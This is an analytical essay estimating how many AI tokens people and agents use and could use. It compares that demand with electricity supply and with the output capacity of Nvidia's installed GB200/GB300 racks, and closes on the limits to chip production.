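Even 11,000 tokens per person per day is far more than 125. Litowitz and colleagues infer from the gap that hardware deployment, not energy, was the binding constraint in 2024. They may be right, but the calculation can't establish it. AI systems actually used the 65 TWh that year, so the chips that used it were already installed. If those systems had produced only 125 tokens per person per day, each token would have taken about 640 joules. It is much more likely that the estimate of use missed many tokens, and that much of the electricity went to training, other kinds of AI and idle chips.

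AI used only 1.6% of the electricity generated in the United States in 2024. This is a better argument for their conclusion, but it doesn't show whether utilities could deliver more electricity to new data centres on time.

Actual use has since overtaken the 2024 budget. The 53,000 tokens a day of early 2026 exceed the 44,500 that the budget allowed, and the mid-2026 figure of 120,000 is more than half of the budget for 2028. Exceeding the budget does not mean that electricity is about to run out, because the budget counts every token as if a model had written it. At the budget's 1.8 joules per token, 53,000 tokens a day would need 1.1 watts per person. But the previous section estimated 0.56 joules for reading a token and 2.8 for writing one, so with eight input tokens for each output token, the same 53,000 would need only about 0.5 watts.

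AI-focused data centres drew about 2 watts per person in 2025. Generating text therefore seems to use less than half of their electricity, even though the estimates per token are for a very large model. The comparison is rough because older chips would use more energy per token and smaller models would use less.

### Heavy users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2026, and Google's Gemini app reached a billion users in October. Even so, chatbot conversations can't account for most of the world's tokens. The Business Engineer puts a chat about code with several exchanges at 3,390 tokens. If every weekly ChatGPT user had ten such chats a day, they would use about 41 trillion tokens a day, less than a tenth of the world total for early 2026.

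Agents use far more tokens than chats do. In the same comparison, an agent used about 4.17 million tokens on a single coding task, which is roughly 1,200 times as many as the chat used and equals the average person's share over eleven weeks.

Companies whose staff use agents all day use far more tokens per person than the world average. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI. That is about 23.5 million a day for each employee, more than 400 times the world average, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1 million of those daily tokens were output. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting our conversations* (2026) gives a higher total of 70 trillion for February 2026, and estimates that Meta was spending close to $50,000 or more per employee per year at list prices.

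Averaged over 24 hours, 23.5 million tokens is about 270 a second, more than the 167 in the LessWrong claim. At the corrected energy per token, each Meta employee's use would take about 175 watts, compared with the 33 watts that each American would get from 10 GW. Meta's figure would fall to about 60 watts if its providers cached 80% of the input, and further with smaller models. Still, a large workforce may already be using more inference per person than the LessWrong claim allowed for.

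Some software engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, though they may spend much less. Epoch AI calculates that $300 would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open model, along with 25 times as many input tokens in either case.

Most businesses spend far less than this. Uber has said it will spend up to $1,500 a month on AI for each engineer, which The Business Engineer reports puts it in the top 10% of 70,000 American businesses by spending per employee. SemiAnalysis estimates that customers in the top 10% provide most of the revenue from model APIs. But it also estimates that Meta accounts for only 3–5% of Anthropic's business, so use is spread across many large customers.

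### What the counts leave out

Token totals count small and large models' tokens alike, though a small model might answer a search query with a tenth of the energy per token that a large one needs. The average price per token gives some evidence of which models people use. Customers spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Exponential View's figures in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* (DeLong, 2026). Dividing that by 40 quadrillion tokens gives about 75 cents per million. An Apple engineer who spent the full $300 on Claude Opus 4.7 would pay about three times as much per million. The low average suggests that small models process many of the tokens, but it also reflects services that people use without paying, such as Google's search summaries.

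It is also unclear whether the totals include cached tokens. Epoch AI assumed that 80% of the input in coding work comes from a cache. Including those tokens would overstate how much computing the chips did, and the error would grow as agents account for more of the use.

AI companies also use their own models, but little of this use is visible to outsiders. Pichai said Google's developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day internally in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May. The May figure is more than Meta's entire workforce used, and about 3% of Google's published total. It covers only developer tools, so it leaves out any tokens that Google's researchers use to test new models or generate training data.

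## How much inference could one person come to use?

A person who spent all day reading text from a very large AI model would need about 10 watts of electricity to generate that text. The same person could need hundreds of watts to keep a few agents working around the clock, because nobody has to read most of what agents read and write. How much inference people come to use therefore depends mainly on how much work they give agents and what that work is worth to them.

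### Text that people read

Someone reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours would get through 240,000 words, or about 320,000 tokens. At the earlier estimate of 2.8 joules per output token, generating that text would take about 250 Wh, or an average of 10 watts over 24 hours. Nobody reads that much, and two hours of reading a day would need little more than 1 watt.

A chatbot also has to read the user's prompts, any documents and the conversation so far. With eight input tokens for every output token, processing this input would add up to 17 watts for the 16-hour reader. Even for this extremely heavy user, the total of 27 watts is less than the 33 watts each American would get in the LessWrong claim.

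Replacing web search with AI would also take little electricity. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional internet search, or about 0.06 watts per person worldwide. The agency also makes a much bigger claim, that today's data-centre electricity could generate more simple text than all adults could read in a year. Kauf (2026) makes this claim in *Powering the Digital Economy* without stating her assumptions.

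If 6 billion adults each read for 16 hours a day, they would read about 700 quadrillion tokens a year. At 2.8 joules per token, generating that text would take 545 TWh, slightly more than the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. That 485 TWh would be enough if adults read for less than about 14 hours a day, or if each token took less than about 2.5 joules, which is likely for simple text from a smaller model. Data centres would also have to stop doing everything else. AI-focused data centres alone, which used 155 TWh, could generate enough text for every adult to read for four and a half hours a day.

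### Tokens that nobody reads

Many models now reason at length before they answer, and users see little of that reasoning. In tests by Chung and colleagues, an answer with reasoning took 23 times as much energy as a conversational one. If everything the 16-hour reader read took that much reasoning, the power needed would rise from 10 watts to about 240.

Agents add far more text. On OpenRouter, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. The two had been level in February, but agents' use had since grown 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold. The exact ratio is uncertain because OpenRouter guesses which customers are agents from their behaviour, such as how often they call tools, and puts a large group in a "mixed" category.

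Much of this text takes little computing because the agents have already processed it. More than 85% of the agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from cached prompts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a share above 95% for a benchmark based on long coding sessions.

Caching can save a great deal of energy. In another benchmark of coding agents, NVIDIA reports that requests average about 27,000 tokens. Reading one from scratch would take about 4.2 Wh at the earlier estimate of 0.56 joules per input token. Reading only the 5% that isn't in a cache would take about 0.2 Wh.

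Caching therefore greatly changes estimates of how much energy people with many agents might use. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, describes a scenario in which a billion people each have 10 agents, each making 1,000 requests a day. At 0.2 Wh per request, the agents would use 2 TWh a day, or an average of 83 watts per person. That is 730 TWh a year, one and a half times what all data centres used in 2025.

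The 0.2 Wh estimate is for a chatbot request. An agent's request of 27,000 tokens would use that much on reading alone, even with 95% of the text coming from a cache. Writing 500 tokens would add 0.4 Wh. Each person would then need about 250 watts, or about 1,900 watts without caching.

By ITU's figures, a billion people with 100 agents each would use 20 TWh a day, about a quarter of the world's electricity and 5% of its energy. They would need 400 agents each to use as much electricity as the world does now. ITU also suggests that 100 agents each would quickly bring them close to the world's total energy consumption, but its own figures don't support this.

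Video could also take a lot of power. Chung and colleagues measured between 7 and 320 Wh for one generated video, so ten videos a day would average 3 to 130 watts. An assistant that watched the world through a camera would mostly use input tokens. If it took in 300 tokens a second for 16 hours a day, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would read about 17 million tokens a day and need about 110 watts. Caching would help less than it does for a coding agent, because most of the input would be new. An assistant that looked only at occasional still images would need far less power.

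The LessWrong figure of 167 tokens a second seems less extreme given these examples. If all of the tokens are output, that is about 14 million output tokens a day. Epoch AI assumes that users expect a model to write at least 35 tokens a second, and five agents writing nonstop at that speed would reach the LessWrong figure.

Generating 167 output tokens a second at 2.8 joules per token would take about 470 watts per person, a third of the average American's electricity use. For 345 million Americans, that would be about 160 GW, nine times what AI-focused data centres drew worldwide in 2025. If everyone on Earth did the same, they would need more electricity than the world now uses for all purposes. These figures leave out the energy used to process what the agents read.

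### The tokens in a day's work

Demand can also be estimated from the work people might want done. This requires a figure for the tokens in a workday-equivalent, meaning AI work that replaces or matches eight hours of human work.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates in two ways how many tokens correspond to a day of human work. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

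Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows how many human "tokens" one model token is worth. The estimate also applies only to tasks the models can do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

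The Effective Altruism Forum post about large-scale inference estimates electricity use from the number of workers. It gives each input a range and runs the calculation hundreds of times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Multiplying the central values for a billion workers gives roughly the same answer.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a year | 1 billion workers × 250 days × 12 million tokens | 3 billion billion |
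| Price customers pay | $1.40 per million tokens | $4.2 trillion |
| Cost of delivering the tokens | 60% of the price | $2.5 trillion |
| Electricity bill | 12% of the delivery cost | $300 billion |
| Electricity used | $0.06 per kilowatt-hour | 5,000 TWh |

That is about 18% of the electricity the world used in 2025. The first version of this estimate assumed about 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million. With the other inputs unchanged, a billion workers would have needed more than 200,000 TWh, seven times the world's electricity use.

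A commenter then pointed the author to SemiAnalysis data on real work with Claude Opus 4.7, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Eight hours of such work cost roughly $7 to $30, which would be 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. The author cut both inputs in response.

The author was right to revise the estimate, because real workflows are better evidence than guesses. But the commenter read the costs off a chart by eye, and analysts' work may be unusually easy to divide into steps and check.

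#### Checking the estimate against the hardware

The model uses prices to convert tokens to electricity, so the energy per token offers a separate check. Dividing 5,000 TWh by the number of tokens gives about 6 joules per token. The hardware estimates are 0.56 joules to read a token and 2.8 to write one, which average 0.65 for an agent that reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. At that rate, the billion workers would need about 540 TWh, roughly a ninth of the 5,000 TWh. This comparison, which is not in the post, combines the post's token count with the energy figures calculated earlier.

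The exact ratio of input to output tokens has little effect on the average energy. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, quotes research in which agents read about 58 tokens for each one they wrote. That ratio would lower the average only to 0.60 joules.

An inconsistency in electricity prices accounts for much of the gap. The post bases the 12% share largely on a 1 GW data centre with an electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year. Running constantly, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The post then converts the bill into energy at 6 cents, a price at which the same money buys two and a half times as much electricity. Using 15 cents throughout lowers the estimate to about 2,000 TWh.

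One writer in the LessWrong exchange put the cost of using a 1 GW data centre at $10–12 billion a year. At that rate, the model's $2.5 trillion would pay for about 230 GW, which also comes to 2,000 TWh.

The remaining difference is a factor of about four. The 60% delivery cost is based on the overall margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, and agents' tokens may have higher margins. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has claimed costs of about 15.5% of its theoretical revenue. Using that share would lower the 2,000 TWh to about 500 TWh, but theoretical revenue is higher than what a company actually collects.

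The hardware estimate may also be too low. It assumes that all chips are recent and always busy, but operators keep older chips in service and need spare capacity for peak hours. Very long contexts also raise the energy per written token. Caching lowers the average energy per token. If 95% of the input came from a cache and took no energy, the average would fall to about 0.13 joules and the total to about 110 TWh.

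Processing 3 billion billion tokens therefore seems more likely to take 500 to 2,000 TWh than 5,000, and it could take less if caching works well. Averaged over the year, 500 to 2,000 TWh is 60 to 230 watts per worker.

The estimates of a workday's tokens also look closer together when converted to energy. The table uses 2.8 joules per token for the first two rows, because Epoch AI treats those tokens as output, and 0.65 for the rest.

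| Basis for the estimate | Million tokens per workday | Kilowatt-hours per workday |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.8–8 | 0.6–6 |
| Analysts' work with Opus 4.7 | 7–30 | 1.3–5.4 |
| Forum model, revised | 12 | 2.2 |
| Forum model, original | 140 | 25 |

The estimates from METR's tasks and from analysts' work differ widely in tokens but cover almost the same range of energy. That overlap is mildly reassuring, though both sets of estimates concern work that computers can already do.

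#### Harder work and more of it

The model's result depends more on the number of tokens per workday than on any other input, and that number could rise as agents take on harder work. An eight-hour task may need more tokens than eight one-hour tasks, because the agent has more to keep track of, more chances to go wrong and more to check. In METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, seemed to need a budget of tens of millions of tokens for tasks of only a few hours. A budget is a maximum, not the amount a company would choose to use, but the figure is a reason to doubt that 12 million tokens per workday will be enough for every kind of work.

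The Forum model estimates how many tokens the world could generate if AI did half of all human work by 2030. If electricity production grew by 1,000 TWh a year for four years, and AI used all of the increase, AI would have 4,000 TWh. Use of 15 million tokens per workday would require 11,000 TWh, and the model concludes that average use would have to stay at around 10 million.

That conclusion is too generous by the model's own numbers. Energy use rises in proportion to tokens, so 4,000 TWh would allow only 5 or 6 million tokens. But at 0.65 joules per token, the same electricity would allow about 50 million. So whether analysts' current workflows would fit within the limit depends on which energy estimate is right.

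Demand could also become very large without a billion people changing how they work. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. Epoch AI calculates that the daily users would consume between 10 and 350 trillion output tokens a day if they all matched the use at Meta, or the most that Apple's reported allowance would buy.

With 25 input tokens for each output token and no caching, that would take about 2 to 68 GW. The world's AI-focused data centres drew 18 GW in 2025. Caching 80% of the input would cut both figures by two-thirds, and the higher one assumes that every engineer uses the full allowance. Even so, about 0.2% of the world's people could plausibly use as much power for inference as everyone uses now.

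Measuring these uses in watts per person lets us compare them with one another and with supply. The last column shows how much power each would take if all 8.2 billion people did it.

| Use | Watts per person | TWh a year for the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Reading AI text for 16 hours a day (output only) | 10 | 750 |
| Ten agents at ITU's 0.2 Wh per request | 83 | 6,000 |
| An assistant watching through a camera | 110 | 8,000 |
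| One AI workday-equivalent each working day | 60–230 | 4,400–16,400 |
| 167 output tokens a second | 470 | 34,000 |

The IEA projects that all data centres, including those unrelated to AI, will use 13 watts per person in 2030. That would be enough for everyone to read as much AI text as they could, but not for everyone to have an assistant that did a full day's work.

### What could hold demand down

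Few people would pay for 167 output tokens a second at today's prices. A year of output at that speed, with 25 input tokens for each output token, would cost about $63,000 from Kimi K2.6 or $320,000 from Claude Opus 4.7. The electricity to generate it would cost about $650 at the American household rate.

Prices could fall a long way before reaching the cost of the hardware. At $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, the 160 GW of data centres would cost about $5,000 a year per American. Many households would find even that too much for an assistant, though people pay similar amounts for cars.

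Companies compare the price with wages. In the Forum model, a day of AI work costs about $17. Epoch AI estimated the cost of an hour of debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. Research quoted by caseymilkweed found that more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a well-paid expert would have charged. That figure excludes failed runs, which customers also pay for.

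Even if each AI worker is cheap, the model's billion workers would cost customers $4.2 trillion a year, about 35 times what they were spending on generative AI in early 2026. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reach a similar conclusion from the number of chips. They estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

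If only a fifth of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye are unsure whether demand will grow fast enough or companies will end up with a glut of agents.

Falling prices would give people more reasons to use agents, making a glut less likely. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Customers may respond by buying many more tokens, which economists call a rebound effect, or by spending less on the same work.

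#### The time it takes to check

Someone also has to decide whether the work is good enough to use. An agent that uses 12 million tokens in a workday, with 25 input tokens for each output token, writes about 460,000 tokens. A person would need nearly three working days to read them all, so one person couldn't supervise even one agent if they had to read everything it wrote.

In practice, a person can check the finished document or run tests on the code. If checking each workday's worth of output takes an hour, one person can supervise eight agents. At 0.65 joules per token, those agents would use about 17 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of about 700 watts. So even if checking limits how many agents a person runs, demand could still be well above the LessWrong figure.

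Agents still need a lot of supervision. OpenAI has reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully over six months. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own organisation, and none met the standard it expected of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

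Unreliable agents don't necessarily use less electricity than reliable ones. People delegate less to them, but failed attempts also use tokens. If half of all attempts fail and a failure uses as many tokens as a success, each accepted result takes twice as many tokens on average as it would without failures. More reliable agents would waste fewer tokens on each task, but people would trust them with more tasks. Agents could also check each other's work, which would save people time but use more inference.

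#### How fast companies change

Most companies and workers have been slow to hand work to AI. Tom's Hardware reports that in a 2026 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Epoch AI reports a survey in which one in five American workers said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Neither survey measures how much work AI does.

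A company that wants to use agents widely has to give them access to its files, decide who is responsible for mistakes and rearrange jobs around them. Better models make some of this easier, for instance if they can use existing software without special connections, but it is still unclear who is liable when an agent makes a costly error.

Slow adoption limits the number of users more than the number of tokens used. A few companies with heavy use can account for a large share of the total, as usage by Meta's employees shows, and agents on OpenRouter grew 14-fold in only six months. Adoption matters more for scenarios in which AI does half of all human work, because those require change in nearly every industry.

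#### When more tokens add little

A person will presumably use the most valuable inference first. An agent that prepares a tax return may save hours, and a second that checks it may catch an error, but a tenth is unlikely to add much. People will add agents only while the next one is worth more than its price, so demand has a limit even if nobody has to read the output.

Research may have a similar limit. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues, according to its summary of his work, that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by how well they can divide a problem, coordinate and combine their results. Adding agents to a problem that can't be divided would use more electricity without producing answers much sooner.

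Better agents could raise this limit by getting more value from each token and by taking on projects that nobody would attempt with today's models, such as months of engineering work. Lower prices would also make less valuable uses worthwhile. Someone who wouldn't pay $17 for an agent to spend a day looking for a cheaper holiday might pay 17 cents.

No source measures how quickly the value of extra inference falls, and current use is a poor guide to it because prices, quotas and unreliable models also affect how much people use. Epoch AI reports, for example, that Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours. Such cuts make customers use fewer tokens than they want at the price they pay.

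## How many tokens can the world's AI chips serve?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the latest AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second with a large open model. That is 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth. The range is wide mainly because the amount of text a model must process before answering varies from a long article to a whole book. Capacity grows severalfold each year, but use has been growing faster.

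### One model on 48,000 racks

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens these chips could serve if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. At the time of the estimate, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index of general capability, roughly level with GPT-5 and 8 points behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. Because Kimi K2.6's design is public, anyone can work out how much computing each token takes.

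The chips are 1.9 million Nvidia GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s. They would fill about 48,000 racks of 72 chips each. They make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in operations per second.

Epoch AI considered requests in which the model reads 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens and then writes 1,000. The shortest request is slightly longer than the average on OpenRouter, the middle one is typical of coding agents, and the longest represents a long coding session. Epoch AI also required that each user receive at least 35 tokens a second, about the speed of several commercial services.

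### How fast one rack can write

To see how the limits on reading and writing combine, Epoch AI calculated how long a GB200 rack would take to do the arithmetic and load data from memory in each stage, starting with the 8,000-token request.

The rack can perform 720 quadrillion operations a second at four-bit precision. Reading 8,000 tokens takes about 512 trillion operations, or 0.7 milliseconds (ms). Comparing the tokens with one another brings the total to about 1 ms for each user.

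The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576,000 gigabytes a second, so loading all the weights takes about 0.87 ms. The rack loads the weights once to read a batch of requests. It loads them 1,000 times to write 1,000-token answers, which takes 868 ms however many users share the batch. It also reloads each user's KV cache for every token, which adds about 0.5 ms per user over the whole answer.

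| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1 ms per user | 0.9 ms, plus almost nothing per user |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5 ms per user | 868 ms, plus 0.5 ms per user |
| Both | 1.5 ms per user | 869 ms, plus 0.5 ms per user |

Writing 1,000 tokens takes half as much arithmetic as reading 8,000 because Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache. Compression reduces the amount of data loaded from memory, but comparing each written token with earlier ones then takes three or four times as much arithmetic. This is usually worthwhile because the arithmetic units are often idle while the model writes.

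Operators can use that spare time to have the rack read the next batch of requests while it writes answers to the current one, a technique called chunked prefill. A batch then takes as long as the larger of the two totals in the table's last row. With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 ms and memory 919 ms, so the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. Each extra user adds little to the batch's time until there are about 870 users. At that point arithmetic and memory both take 1.3 seconds, and the rack writes about 670,000 tokens a second. With 2,000 users, it would write no more tokens per second, and each user would wait longer.

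If the rack instead finished reading before it began to write, serving 870 users would take 2.2 seconds, so overlapping the stages raises output by about two-thirds. The crossover of 870 users is approximate because Epoch AI gives the arithmetic time for writing as 0.3 ms per user in one place and 0.5 ms in another. Using 0.3 ms would move the crossover to about 1,090 users.

Longer requests reach the arithmetic limit with far fewer users, because the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the request's length. For inputs of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users.

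Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When several proposals pass, the large model produces several tokens for one loading of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing for a batch of a given size. The overall gain is only 1.6 to 2 times, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up reading. It also doesn't raise the rack's maximum output, since at 870 users the arithmetic units are already fully used and can't do the extra checking. It mainly lets a rack approach that maximum with fewer users, who each get faster answers.

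### Checking the calculation against benchmarks

With both techniques and some allowance for work that can't overlap, Epoch AI's model gives 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second for one rack and 36 billion for all racks combined. No real rack would reach these speeds, because chips lose time communicating with one another and waiting for software.

To estimate the losses, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as independent of chip vendors. Epoch AI took 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, and looked for the corrections that best matched the measured delays. In the best fit, chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and each step of writing takes an extra 5 ms.

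The 30% is low partly because it includes time spent moving data between chips. The 5 ms would limit a single user to 200 steps a second, but in a large batch hundreds of users share each step.

These corrections reduce a GB200 rack's output to 400,000 tokens a second. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the 65% correction for arithmetic, which alone lowers output from 640,000 to 416,000. The estimate for short requests therefore depends mostly on that one fitted number.

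The estimate also depends on extrapolation. Before calibration, the calculated speeds were on average five times those measured in the benchmark. The error was smaller in the faster runs, so Epoch AI applied a much smaller correction to full racks. But even the fastest runs of this model came from systems substantially smaller than a 72-chip rack. If the fivefold error applied to full racks as well, the total for short requests would be about 7 billion tokens a second instead of 20 billion.

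### What the estimate means for each person

The first two columns of numbers below are from Epoch AI, except for the monthly figure for 25,000-token requests. The last column adds the input the chips would process at the same time.

| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens a second | Output tokens per person per month | Input and output tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 7 million | 180 billion |
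| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 2 million | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 150,000 | 65 billion |

When requests grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, output falls by 70% because the chips process more input for each token they generate, but they still process almost as many tokens in total. At 128,000 tokens, comparing each token with so many others takes up most of the arithmetic, so the total falls too.

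At 2,500 watts each, the 3.4 million chips would draw about 8.5 GW, close to the 10 GW in the LessWrong claim. If the chips served only Americans, each American could have 58 output tokens a second with short requests, about ten times reading speed, or 1.4 with the longest requests. Both rates are for a model with about a thirtieth as many active parameters as the LessWrong writer assumed.

The figure for the longest requests is probably too low for agents, though. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange, so the model processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch before it writes 1,000. An agent would have fewer than 6,400 new tokens to process if more than 95% of its input were cached, as in the benchmark by Quilici and colleagues.

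Memory would become the main limit. A user's KV cache at this length is about 4.5 gigabytes, and the rack has to load all of it for every token it generates for that user. At 30% of peak memory bandwidth, a rack could generate about 38,000 tokens a second, and all the racks together about 1.8 billion, before any gain from speculative decoding. This rough calculation suggests that caching could more than triple Epoch AI's figure of 500 million.

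#### Spare capacity on paper

Exponential View estimates that the world processed about 5 billion tokens a second in early 2026. Epoch AI concludes that the chips could have served all of them with Kimi K2.6, at least at the two shorter lengths. This comparison understates the spare capacity, because the 5 billion includes input tokens. At eight input tokens per output token, only about 560 million were output, and the chips could have generated 36 times as many. Even at 128 input tokens per output token, the chips had 13 times the capacity the world was using.

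But in March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of SemiAnalysis reported that computing capacity was scarce and that rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. They thought Anthropic would have grown faster with more capacity.

Several adjustments bring the two pictures closer together. Training takes perhaps 35% of AI computing. Many customers also want larger models than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that half of that price is profit, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot, charges little more than its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 takes nearly four times as much computing per token. Operators also need enough chips for their busiest hours, when demand might be twice the average. However, Epoch AI left out about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and including it would widen the gap.

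Even after all of these adjustments, the world would have had roughly three to eight times the capacity it needed in early 2026. This estimate assumes every customer used a model as demanding as GPT-5.5, which is unlikely, and its factor of two for busy hours is only illustrative.

Some of the apparent surplus may belong to companies that already had enough computing capacity. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A company with idle chips doesn't help Anthropic's customers unless it rents them out. Other chips were generating video or doing work that token counts miss, and some that Nvidia had sold may not have been running yet. So the shortage that customers saw in early 2026 is not good evidence that all the world's chips were in full use.

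### How quickly demand could overtake supply

The computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, according to Epoch AI. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how fast the supply of tokens can grow, so Epoch AI's model has supply growing about 3.4-fold a year at every request length. The model has demand growing about tenfold a year.

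After two years at these rates, supply would be about 12 times as large and demand 100 times as large, so demand would have grown 8.7 times as much as supply. If the world really had three to eight times the capacity it needed in early 2026, demand would catch up in one to two years.

More recent figures show both faster and slower growth in supply. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, and computing at eight-bit precision 2.6-fold. The figure for agents comes from a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It is probably the better guide to how many tokens agents can use, because loading long caches depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

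| Growth in supply each year | Growth in demand relative to supply after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (eight-bit computing) | 3.8 | 15 |
| 3.4-fold (May estimate) | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 4.6-fold (agents' work) | 2.2 | 4.7 |

Even at the fastest of these rates, supply falls well behind if demand grows tenfold. Supply growth has also slowed since the start of the AI boom. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It may be slowing further, but the recent decline isn't statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

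Demand is the weak point in the comparison. AI companies actually processed ten times as many tokens, so their systems must have had the capacity to do so. The supply of chips didn't grow that fast, so companies must have made up the difference with idle capacity, better software, caching or smaller models. If the average token needed about a third as much computing each year as the year before, supply growing 3.4-fold a year could keep up with tenfold annual growth in tokens indefinitely.

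Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know what size of model processed the tokens, or whether small or large models account for most of the growth. Prices also changed over the period, which affects how much people use. GPT-4o, for example, launched at between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's launch price. Efficiency gains can increase demand for large models by making them more useful, but can also reduce it by letting small models do the same work. Epoch AI therefore expects that in a shortage, the largest models would still be used for the most valuable work, such as coding, while everyday users would move to smaller ones.

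#### The world's software engineers

Epoch AI calculated that demand from software engineers comes to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, based on use at Meta and the reported allowance at Apple. With requests of 25,000 tokens, that is between 3% and 67% of what the Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) could supply. With requests of 128,000 tokens, it is between 40% and 800%.

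The top of that range, 4 billion tokens a second, is less alarming than it looks. It assumes that 14 million engineers each spend $300 a day, or about $1.5 trillion a year in total, all on Kimi K2.6. At the price of Claude Opus 4.7, the same money would buy a fifth as many tokens, though each would probably take more computing. If caching raises the supply for long requests to 1.8 billion tokens a second, 4 billion is only about twice the supply.

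Epoch AI concluded that a compute shortage was probably near or already under way, especially for agents with long contexts. That seems right for the largest models if use keeps growing tenfold a year. Epoch's supply figures give less reason to expect a shortage of compute for smaller models, because the same chips can serve many more tokens from them.

### What limits chip production

An advanced AI chip has three main inputs: a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all logic dies for these chips, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts each die next to stacks of HBM. Its version of this process is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

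According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones and personal computers use much of the remaining logic. Epoch AI explains that AI companies could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers for space in TSMC's factories. For packaging and HBM, there were almost no other buyers to outbid, so AI companies could get more only if suppliers expanded.

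That helped make HBM what Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production in late 2025. A Micron executive said in December that the gap between supply and demand was the largest they had seen in their 25-year career.

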